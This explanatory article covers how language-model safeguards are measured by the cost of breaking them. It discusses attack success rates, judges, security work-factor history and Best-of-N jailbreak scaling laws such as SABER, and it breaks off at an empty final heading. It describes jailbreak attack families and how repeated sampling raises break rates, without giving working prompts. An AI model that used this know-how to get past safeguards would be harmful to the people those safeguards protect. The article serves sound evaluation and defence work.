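# Measuring language-model safeguards by what it costs to break them

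## What is a cost-to-break metric, and what does a success rate leave out?

A cost-to-break metric measures a language model's safeguards by the resources an attacker needs to get past them. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers want them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers count these resources in questions put to the model, text, computation, money or hours of work. Computer security experts have long rated systems by such a "work factor", the effort an adversary needs to breach them. Researchers studying language models have mostly reported a simpler measure, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works.

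### Safeguards, jailbreaks and judges

A safeguard is anything a provider uses to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, similarly defines safeguards as technical interventions by developers that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists safeguards at different points between the user's question and the model's answer: filters that screen what the user types, safety instructions in the standing text that precedes a conversation, training that makes the model refuse, controls that act while the model is writing, and filters on the finished answer. A commercial model may have several of these at once, and an attacker then has to get through all of them.

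A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for one request and fail on the next. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable one that gets through consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. Whoever runs the test decides how wide that variety must be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, required a universal jailbreak to succeed on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain, such as explosives or cyberattacks, which meant at least 54 of the 72 requests.

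The judge decides whether a response counts as a break. It may be a person, but large tests tend to use another language model or a simple program that looks for phrases of refusal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which the judge decides the attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts the attacker's goals and a single goal may take many attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the rate with the number of tries. Its ASR@B is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B target calls, where a target call is one response generated by the model under attack.

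### Two models, both at 100%

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show what a success rate leaves out. Each is asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%, although the second model took ten times as many attempts to break. Allowing only one attempt would separate them, at 100% and 0%, but the second model would then score the same as one that never complies.

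Published comparisons have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one attack method scored 89% on a version of the model Llama 2 and a rival method scored 31%. The testers had drawn 392 responses per request for the first method and picked the most promising one, but had drawn only one response per request for the second. Readers can't tell from the two percentages how much of the difference came from the method rather than the extra tries. Of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured attacks by success rate alone.

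Once a success rate reaches 100%, it also cannot show whether safeguards are becoming harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported a 100% success rate across all the systems examined, even though the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models.

One remedy is to give less credit for later successes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) gives full credit for a success on the first target call and progressively less for later ones, down to 0.8 for a success that uses the whole budget. The two imaginary models would then score 100% and 80%. This is better than a tie, but a tenfold difference in attempts becomes a difference of only 20 percentage points, and the researchers had to choose the size of the discount. Reporting the cost itself avoids that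 choice.

### Three costs from one set of results

"The cost" can mean at least three things, and each gives a different number for the same test results. Suppose a tester tries an attack on ten harmful requests, allows at most ten calls to the target model for each, and moves to the next request as soon as the attack succeeds. The results below are invented.

| Request | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
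|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls used | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Success? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Seven of ten requests yielded, so ASR@10 is 70%. The test took 56 target calls in all.

Cost per success is total spending divided by the number of successes, here 56 / 7 = 8 calls. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on defending models in long conversations, calculates the same quantity by dividing average spending per request by the success rate, here 5.6 / 0.7. The total should include the 30 calls spent on H, I and J. Leaving them out would lower the figure to 26 / 7, or about 3.7 calls, which is what an attacker would need if they knew beforehand which requests to skip.

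Cost to first break is the expected spending of an attacker who stops at the first success. Suppose the attacker will accept any of the ten answers, takes the requests in random order, and tries each up to ten times. Each of the three requests that fail all ten calls has a one-in-eight chance of coming before all seven that succeed, so the expected waste is 3 × 1/8 × 10 = 3.75 calls. The successful request takes 3.7 calls on average, for a total of about 7.5. An attacker who instead tries every request once before trying any twice needs 5.5 calls on average, because request A succeeds on its first call and is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. An attacker who wants only the answer to request H makes ten calls and gets nothing.

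Threshold cost is the smallest budget at which the success rate reaches a chosen level, often 50% of requests. Five of the ten requests succeed within four calls, so He and colleagues would count the threshold cost as 4 calls per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues average the calls the attacker actually makes under that limit. Their figure is lower, at 32 calls over ten requests or 3.2 each, because requests A to D succeed early. The success rate never reaches 80% in this test. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the threshold cost in such a case as infinite, but the results show only that it is more than ten calls. Statisticians call this a censored result because the test ended before success reached the threshold.

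The three figures are similar in this small example, but a universal jailbreak can make them very different. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 calls to the target model to find a jailbreak that then works on nine requests in ten. The first useful answer takes about 1,000 calls. If the attacker then uses the jailbreak on another 1,000 requests, the total is 2,000 calls for 900 successes, or about 2.2 calls per success. The larger figure applies to someone who wants a single dangerous recipe, and the smaller one to a fraud operation that needs output in bulk. Timm and colleagues give an average cost per universal jailbreak found and a separate estimate for an attacker who stops at the first, since a real attacker may need only one.

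### Units, and who pays

Target calls are the easiest unit to count. The attacker has to make them within the provider's usage limits, and the provider has to serve them. Menon and Cheng add that every extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, track spending more closely, because providers charge customers by the token and an attacker who uses a helper model pays for its tokens too. FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, measure the computation done by whoever runs the hardware, which is the provider for the target model and the attacker for anything run on the attacker's own machines. Dollars combine the attacker's purchases into one total, though a total based on model prices, like that of Timm and colleagues, leaves out the work of building the attack tools. Hours measure skilled labour, which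 the attacker supplies or, in a test, someone pays red-teamers to supply by attacking the system to find its weaknesses.

These units have no fixed conversion rate. One call to the target model may return a two-line refusal or several pages of text. An attack that makes few target calls may first make hundreds of calls to a helper model. For this reason, He and colleagues count the two kinds of call separately, while Ehghaghi and colleagues convert all computation, including the judge's, into FLOPs.

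### Four choices behind every figure

Whatever the unit, the same model can have different cost-to-break figures depending on the attacker's access, the set of attacks, the definition of success and the stopping rule.

An attacker's access ranges from black-box to white-box. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker also has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to help. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters for download. Running a private copy also avoids the filters that a provider puts around a hosted model. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

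Attacks can be grouped into families by how they search. Fixed-template attacks insert a request into prewritten prompts that disguise it, and they end once the attacker has tried every template. Repeated sampling resends a request, often with small random changes, until the target gives a harmful response. In rewriting attacks, a second language model revises the prompt, usually based on the target's last refusal. Gradient-based search uses a model's parameters to adjust the prompt piece by piece, so it needs white-box access to the target or to a stand-in. Xu and colleagues divide attacks more finely, into seven types. A single attack can also be run with different settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) warns that the best-case success rates of two attacks may not be comparable if one is more sensitive to its settings.

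The choice of attacks matters so much because a real attacker can use the cheapest one that works. A cost measured with one family of attacks is only an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker would pay. A censored result, where none of the tested attacks succeeds, doesn't give even that upper limit. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 jailbreak variants that didn't adapt to the target's responses and found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so their estimate for that model is "more than $14,200" in every domain. But AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both findings can be true because the $14,200 figure applies to an attacker who searches the way Timm and colleagues did.

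The definition of success can change the figure even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages rare in training data. They ran 50 requests on each of three models, for 150 cases. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, or 96.0%. A stricter judge, a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4, or 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The attack drew four responses per case, 600 in total, so each success took an average of about 4 calls to the target model under the lenient judge and 150 under the strict one.

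Strict judges also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the true breaks. Misses inflate the measured cost per success. If a judge misses 23.6% of successes and makes no other error, that cost is about 31% too high.

Finally, the stopping rule determines when an attacker gives up on a request and whether they stop after succeeding. In the invented test, the tester gave up after ten calls and used 8 calls per success. Giving up after four would have produced five successes in 32 calls, or 6.4 calls each. Making all ten calls on every request, even after a success, would have taken 100 calls for the same seven successes, or 14.3 each. Real protocols also differ in this way. Some attacks in *TRACE* run three full conversations per request regardless of the outcome,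 while others stop at the first success. The unit of cost also varies, from conversational turns to whole attempts to rounds of search. *TRACE* therefore reports each attack's cost as a multiple of the same attack's cost on an undefended model.

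## How did computer security put a price on breaking in?

A secret key is the easiest safeguard to price. A key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try, on average, about half of them. The expected cost is half of 2ⁿ multiplied by the cost of one try, and every extra digit doubles it. Success is also clear, because a key either unlocks the message or doesn't. Since the 1970s, security researchers have looked for a similar figure for systems that have no keys to count.

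### Work factor

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* borrowed the work factor principle from analysts of physical security. The principle is to compare the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing at a terminal, at an assumed ten seconds a guess, would need 53 days without a break to try them all, so the password might be good enough. But the time needed depends on the attacker's equipment. A computer making a million guesses a second, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought possible in industrial or military espionage, would try every possibility in under half a second.

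Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle applied "only imperfectly" to computers. Many protection mechanisms can't be broken by trying possibilities one by one, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a programming mistake. They thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that wait or search would take. A designer also couldn't easily prove that there was no cheap way in, since that would mean anticipating every possible threat.

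Counting keys can also mislead, because the number of keys is only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher. A better attack may need almost none. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and trying them all at a million a second would take roughly 13 trillion years. But a patient reader can break it with pencil and paper, because the letters that replace the most common letters in the language become the most common in the coded message.

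Cryptographers usually estimate the minimum an attacker must spend to produce any break. Chosen Plaintext (2015), a website on cryptography, contrasts this with the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of adding one more victim to an attack. In its example, an attack costs $1 million without a particular victim and $1.01 million with them. That person has $100,000 at stake and costs only $10,000 to add, so the million-dollar minimum does little to protect them if an attacker is already spending that much. There is the same gap between the cost of the first answer from a universal jailbreak and the cost of the thousandth.

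### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a machine by how long it is likely to run before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted an equivalent for security, because the official ratings then graded how carefully a developer had built a system, not how well it withstood attack. They replaced time with the attacker's effort, since a system that nobody attacks may run forever without a breach. Effort could include money, hours, skill, practice on a different system, or a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size and hardly at all on time.

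If E is the effort needed for the next breach, their security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system is still intact after an attacker has spent e. In the invented test of ten requests, five had not yielded after four calls, so R(4) = 0.5. The hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, describes how likely a break is with the next bit of effort, given that everything so far has failed. Nine of the ten requests survived the first call and two of those yielded on the second, which makes the hazard at that point 2/9.

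Extrapolating from a short test depends on how the hazard changes with effort. If it stays constant at λ, then R(e) = exp(−λe), the average effort needed for a breach is 1/λ, and an attacker who has failed for a hundred hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as in the first. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons why the hazard could fall, because attackers try their most promising ideas first, or rise, because they learn from failure. For example, when an attacker guesses a password without repeats, the chance that the next guess works rises to 1/(n − m) after *m* wrong guesses out of *n* possibilities. The two tendencies might roughly cancel, but Littlewood and colleagues had no data to show whether they do.

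They also raised the possibility that R never falls to zero, so that there is some chance no amount of effort would succeed. The average effort needed is then infinite, although the effort needed for a 50% chance of success may still be finite. If the hazard is constant and attackers are independent, a thousand people spending an hour each are as dangerous as one person spending a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this, since attackers may all draw on the same few ideas or tell each other what they have learned.

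Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) later described two experiments on measuring effort and reward in *Towards operational measures of computer security*. Effort was not simple to measure because it has so many components. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, a 1996 thesis, lists education, skill, experience, resources, computer time, time online and working hours. Littlewood and colleagues had advised starting with systems of modest security, because researchers could observe enough breaches to fit a curve only in those systems. This is an awkward limitation because people most want effort estimates for systems that are hardly ever breached.

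### A market for flaws

Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed letting attackers reveal their own costs instead of modelling them. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined the cost to break a system as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". He said the metric was not new. Cryptographers already priced attacks using the cheapest current tools and the best known techniques, and RSA had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break keys of the kind its system used. Schechter contributed a way to get such a price for ordinary software.

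A company can find an upper limit on the cost of breaking a rival's product by offering money for one working exploit. If someone sells it for $100, a criminal could have bought it for $100 too, so breaking the product costs at most $100. The company can find a lower limit for its own product by offering a reward for every new flaw and fixing each one until the reports stop. Schechter argued that anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have done so and collected, and would have had no reason to sell to a criminal who was offering less. The company can then claim that a break costs at least the unclaimed reward.

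A company that offers a fixed reward overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter suggested a reward that starts low and grows. In an example from *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004), an imaginary company releases its product and offers $250 for a security flaw, then raises the reward by $1 an hour until someone claims it. (The paper says $1 a day, but its sums only work by the hour.) After 32 days without a claim, the reward is $1,018. A tester who already knows of a flaw would like to wait for a higher reward, but another tester may report the same flaw first.

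That argument works only if testers tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If they do, repairing one flaw leaves the next about as easy to find, and testers may keep claiming any reward large enough to be worth advertising. Ozment added practical objections. A tester can report a flaw and then sell it on the black market before it is repaired. An engineer can plant flaws for a friend to discover. New customers use the software in ways the testers never tried, so a product that seemed finished may suddenly produce a run of expensive claims. Ozment also noted that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because the reward must also cover the tester's risks and transaction costs. I would add that an offer can attract only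 people who hear about it and are willing to deal with the company.

Even a correct cost means little without the attacker's possible gain. Schechter's rule of thumb was that a system costing $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, took up that exception, because thieves can reuse one flaw against everyone who runs the same software. In slightly simplified notation, an exploit is worth

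V = (sL − cF) / d

to a thief who robs one victim after another. Here s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the loot, c is the chance of conviction, F is the dollar equivalent of the punishment, and d is the chance that each use exposes the flaw and leads to its repair. The division by d is there because an exploit lasts for 1/d thefts on average.

An exploit that can be reused may be worth far more than any single theft. In an invented example, each victim holds $10,000, and each attempted theft has an 80% chance of success, a 1% chance of a punishment worth $100,000 and a 5% chance of exposing the exploit. Each attempt then brings in $8,000 − $1,000 = $7,000 on average, and the exploit lasts for an average of 20 attempts, so it is worth $140,000. A thief could profitably pay $50,000 to find it, even though no victim holds more than $10,000. Doubling the chance of exposure to 10% would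 halve the exploit's value without making the flaw any harder to find. Accordingly, Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, treated the cost of finding a flaw as one of several factors in risk, along with the number of potential adversaries.

### Points for smartcards, minutes for safes

Certifiers can't wait for a market, so they rate the attacker they have tested against. Laboratories using the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, rate "attack potential". For each weakness they report, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) has evaluators record and score the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need. At the most demanding level, the product fails if an attacker with "High" potential or less could exploit any weakness. Evaluators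 report a weakness that requires more than "High" potential as a "residual" vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

Smartcards have their own scale, which GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, sets out as follows.

| Points an attack requires | The card resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | no rating |
| 16–20 | Basic potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential |
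| 31 or more | High potential |

A card whose easiest working attack scores 27 points therefore resists a Moderate attacker but not a High one. Smartcard evaluators score identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, while the general method combines the two. Separate scores are useful when an attack takes months to discover in a laboratory but only an afternoon to repeat. Evaluators of other hardware also adjust the list of factors. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, has separate entries for access to samples and for the window of opportunity. The points are a convention and don't convert to dollars, so a rating of 30 doesn't mean that a card is twice as expensive to break as one rated at 15.

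Safe ratings are simpler. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers attack the door of a TL-15 safe with tools such as drills of up to half an inch. The safe passes if they fail to open it or make a hole of at least six square inches within 15 minutes, counting only the time a tool is working on the safe. For TL-30, the testers get 30 minutes and can also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. They also have the blueprints, and Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, adds that they may take the safe apart beforehand. None of that preparation counts towards the rating, so a burglar without it would need longer than the rated time.

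UL (2009), the American testing organisation behind these ratings, lists classes up to TXTL-60X6, for which testers may use torches and explosives and attack the safe's body as well as its door. Each label thus specifies a set of tools and a minimum time. A TL-15 safe has survived 15 minutes of drilling, but the rating doesn't indicate how long it would last against a torch.

### What carries over to language models

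The basic comparison between the cost of an attack and the attacker's means carries over well to language models. Ehghaghi and colleagues take the work factor as their model and argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible. Effort-to-breach curves also carry over, with calls to the target model or computation on the horizontal axis. The smartcard evaluators' practice of scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its use suits universal jailbreaks. AI companies' bounties for jailbreaks resemble Schechter's open offer. The estimate of more than $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol most resembles a safe rating, because it is a minimum for one set of tools.

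The key-length calculation does not carry over to language models. A password has one correct value among a known number of possibilities, whereas many different prompts may get a model to answer a harmful request, and nobody knows how many there are or how hard they are to find. A wrong password also stays wrong, and Littlewood and colleagues could assume that an attacker would not repeat a failed attack. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a refused prompt may work when the attacker sends it again.

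Schechter's lower limit is also harder to establish for language models, because it depends on repairs that last. A programmer can often correct the faulty code behind a reported flaw and confirm that the exploit no longer works, but training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave a reworded version working. The developer then has to decide whether that version is a new flaw or the old one. Disputes over test results are also harder to settle than they are for safes, where testers can measure the hole. Language-model testers have to rely on a judge, and two judges can disagree widely about the same answers.

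## How does the chance of a break grow with the attacker's spending?

If a refused prompt may work when the attacker sends it again, the attacker can raise the chance of a break by paying for more attempts. A success-cost curve shows how much each extra attempt adds by plotting the attack success rate against spending per request. Its height at spending e is therefore 1 − R(e), where R is Littlewood and colleagues' security function. In the invented test of ten requests, the curve starts at 10% after one call, passes 50% at the fourth and levels off at 70% from the eighth.

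### Summaries that disagree

Testers usually reduce the curve to one number. They can report the success rate at a fixed budget, the threshold cost, or the area under the curve divided by the maximum spending. The last is the curve's average height, 51% in the invented test. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) use the undivided area to compare AI agents, which are models that can operate software tools. Their attacker tries up to ten plans for each harmful task. A larger area means the successful plan tends to come earlier, so the area can distinguish two agents that end the test with the same success rate.

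All these summaries rank two models in the same order if one curve lies above the other throughout. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the summary. For example, an attack might break model X on 30% of requests at the first call and on 55% from the eleventh call onwards. The same attack might break model Y on 10% of requests through the fortieth call and on 90% after that.

| Summary | Model X | Model Y | Harder to break |
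|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate within 10 calls | 30% | 10% | Y |
| Success rate within 100 calls | 55% | 90% | X |
| Threshold cost for 50% of requests | 11 calls | 41 calls | Y |
| Threshold cost for 80% of requests | more than 100 calls | 41 calls | X |
| Average height over 50 calls | 50% | 26% | Y |
| Average height over 100 calls | 52.5% | 58% | X |

Y is the better choice against attackers who give up after 40 calls, and X is better against those who persist. The area isn't enough to choose between them, because its ranking depends on where the tester stops.

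The curves for real attacks can also cross. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One makes random changes to the text, and the other uses a specially trained model. The random attack did worse on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other attack.

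### Independent attempts

The curve is easiest to derive for a single request when every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The probability p that an attempt succeeds is the constant hazard of the previous section, counted per attempt. With p = 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of a break. The attacker certainly makes the first attempt, makes the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, so the expected number of attempts is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p, or 100 here. The median is only 69, because a few unlucky attackers need several hundred attempts and pull up the average.

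Requests differ in difficulty, however, and a mixture of easy and hard ones behaves unlike any single request. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 on nine requests and 0.001 on a tenth. The nine take 2 attempts each on average and the tenth takes 1,000, so the mean over all ten is (9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10, or about 102, which is far from the average for any one request. The median is 2, because 45% of breaks come on the first attempt and 68% within two, so it describes the nine easy requests but not the hard one.

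Averaging the probabilities first gives an even worse answer. The mean chance of success per attempt is 0.45, which would suggest about 2.2 attempts per break and a 99.7% success rate after ten attempts. The true rate after ten attempts is 90%. By then nearly all the easy requests have been broken, so the hazard (the chance that the next attempt works on a surviving request) has fallen from 45% to about 0.5%, even though neither the attacker nor the model has changed.

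### The power law of 2024

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) first measured this kind of curve at large scale, using repeated sampling with small random changes. It tried 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, up to 10,000 times each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 0.6% for a single unaltered request, 41% after 100 varied attempts and 78% after 10,000. Luck played a large part, since a prompt that had already worked succeeded again only about 20% of the time when resent.

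For most models, the results fitted

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the formula makes that share fall as a power of N. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 7,200 or 10,000. Their forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

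This result was puzzling because, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a single request remains unbroken after N attempts should fall as (1 − p)ᴺ. That is exponential, and eventually much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests do follow exponential curves and showed that the power law comes from averaging them. After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the share with p below 1/N is proportional to N⁻ᵇ. They proved that this distribution of very hard requests is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. It also explained an exception in the 2024 data, where success on Llama 3 8B had risen faster than a power law allows.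 Every request to that model had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

### SABER

If the hard requests determine the curve, a tester can estimate how many there are and use that to calculate the rest of the curve. SABER, a method from Feng and colleagues, does this in three steps.

First, the tester makes n attempts on each request, say 100, and counts the successes. The second step is to fit a Beta distribution to the chances of success across requests. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Working with counts matters because a request that never yielded in 100 attempts may have p = 0.005 or p = 0.00001, and the fit allows for both. In the third step, the tester averages (1 − p)ᴺ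 over the fitted distribution, which gives

unbroken share after N attempts ≈ C × N⁻ᵅ,

where C depends on α and β. Feng and colleagues usually replace C with the measured result at n attempts:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)ᵅ.

Suppose that 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and that α is 0.3. The unbroken share at 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × (1/10)^0.3, or about 0.2, so the forecast is 80%. At 10,000 attempts it is 90%. Halving the unbroken share always takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is about ten times for α = 0.3 and twice for α = 1. A small α therefore means slow progress for the attacker. (Feng and colleagues describe a small α as rapid growth in risk at one point, but their formula implies the opposite.)

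The same equation also gives the threshold cost, which is much more sensitive to α than the success rate is. In this example, an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts to reach a 90% success rate. The figure would be 25,600 if α were 0.25 and about 5,250 if it were 0.35. An error in α that moves the forecast success rate by a few points can double or halve the forecast cost.

For α of 1 or less, the mean number of attempts is infinite. The mean is the sum of the unbroken shares after 0, 1, 2, 3 and more attempts, and a sum of terms proportional to N⁻ᵅ grows without limit unless α is greater than 1. Each request with p above zero still takes a finite number of attempts on average, 1/p. But the average over requests doesn't converge, because a longer list tends to include a request hard enough to outweigh all the others. A test with a spending cap produces a finite average, but that average mostly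 reflects the cap. With α = 0.3, raising a large cap tenfold raises average spending per request about fivefold. Medians and threshold costs don't have this problem as long as the curve reaches the chosen level.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests to establish the true curves, then used SABER to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points because it treats every request with no successes as unbreakable. SABER's largest error was 6 points, and it tended to underestimate the success rate.

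The twelve fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, and ten were below 1, so the mean was usually infinite. Even so, a first break can take few attempts. For the random-text attack on GPT-4.1-mini, one judge's results gave α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The average chance of success per attempt is therefore α/(α + β), or 0.15, and an attacker who picks a random request each time needs about 7 attempts for a first break.

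The threshold costs are less well tested. Feng and colleagues compared three predictions with the true number of attempts needed for 95% success, and the errors were 4%, 12% and 19%. But each prediction used 200 attempts per request, and the true numbers were 223, 320 and 484, so the method did not have to extrapolate far. The Beta distribution also failed a statistical test of fit in two of the twelve combinations and was marginal in a third. Both language models were cheap to run, and the study had no budget for the most expensive ones.

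Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already fitted the distribution at the core of SABER to counts of successes, for mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks. They also proposed giving more of the test budget to the hardest requests, since easy ones provide little information about the tail. In simulations that divided 10,000 attempts among requests, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

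### Power law or exponential?

SABER's power law depends on some requests having a p arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, worked out what happens if a strong attack removes those requests. Let e^(−μ) be the highest probability of a safe answer that any request can approach. The unbroken share after k attempts is then roughly

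C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where ν depends on how many requests are close to that limit. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a real chance of an unsafe answer, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. With ν = 0.3 and μ = 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts halves the power-law factor but divides the exponential one by about 8,000.

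Halder and colleagues found the slower, power-law pattern when they sent harmful requests to Llama and OLMo models without any added text. When they added text optimised to defeat the safeguards, the curves bent towards the exponential. How far they bent depended on how strong the model was relative to the attack. Results for GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law under attack, while those for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B departed from it substantially. A safeguard that only makes success rarer on every request might therefore be much less durable than one that leaves some requests almost unbreakable.

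Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this explanation of the crossover. A test has a finite list of requests. Once all but the hardest have been broken, the curve follows that last request, whose probability of remaining unbroken falls exponentially. The crossover would then appear on any finite list, even if the wider population of harmful requests had no lower limit on p. Biroli made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests and found that the crossover came earlier on shorter lists drawn from them, as this account predicts.

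The two explanations are hard to tell apart using the Kempner results, because a stronger attack also raises p for the hardest request on the list, which would move the bend into the tested range under either explanation. Testers could distinguish them by adding requests to the list. If the bend then moves to larger budgets, it comes from the list rather than the model.

Biroli also objects that the exponent changes even before the bend. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000. Biroli's alternative model makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution does. Fitted to at most 100 different prompts per request, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the Beta distribution was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.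 These experiments mostly used a white-box attack on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A human check of one model found that only 14% of the responses the main judge counted as breaks were truly harmful. The comparison between the methods held under a stricter judge, but the attempt counts are weak evidence about real harm.

The choice of distribution also determines whether the mean number of attempts needed for a break is infinite. Biroli's fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B imply about 16 attempts for the median request and a mean of about 93, whereas a Beta distribution with α below 1 would give an infinite mean. The difference comes almost entirely from requests too hard for anyone to have measured.

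A third possibility is that some requests never succeed. Feng and colleagues describe a version of their model in which a fixed share of requests has p = 0, so the curve levels off below 100%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* similarly fits a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Tests can't easily distinguish requests that never succeed from those that rarely do. If a request has a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt, 10,000 attempts will all fail about nine times in ten.

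### Tests that end without a break

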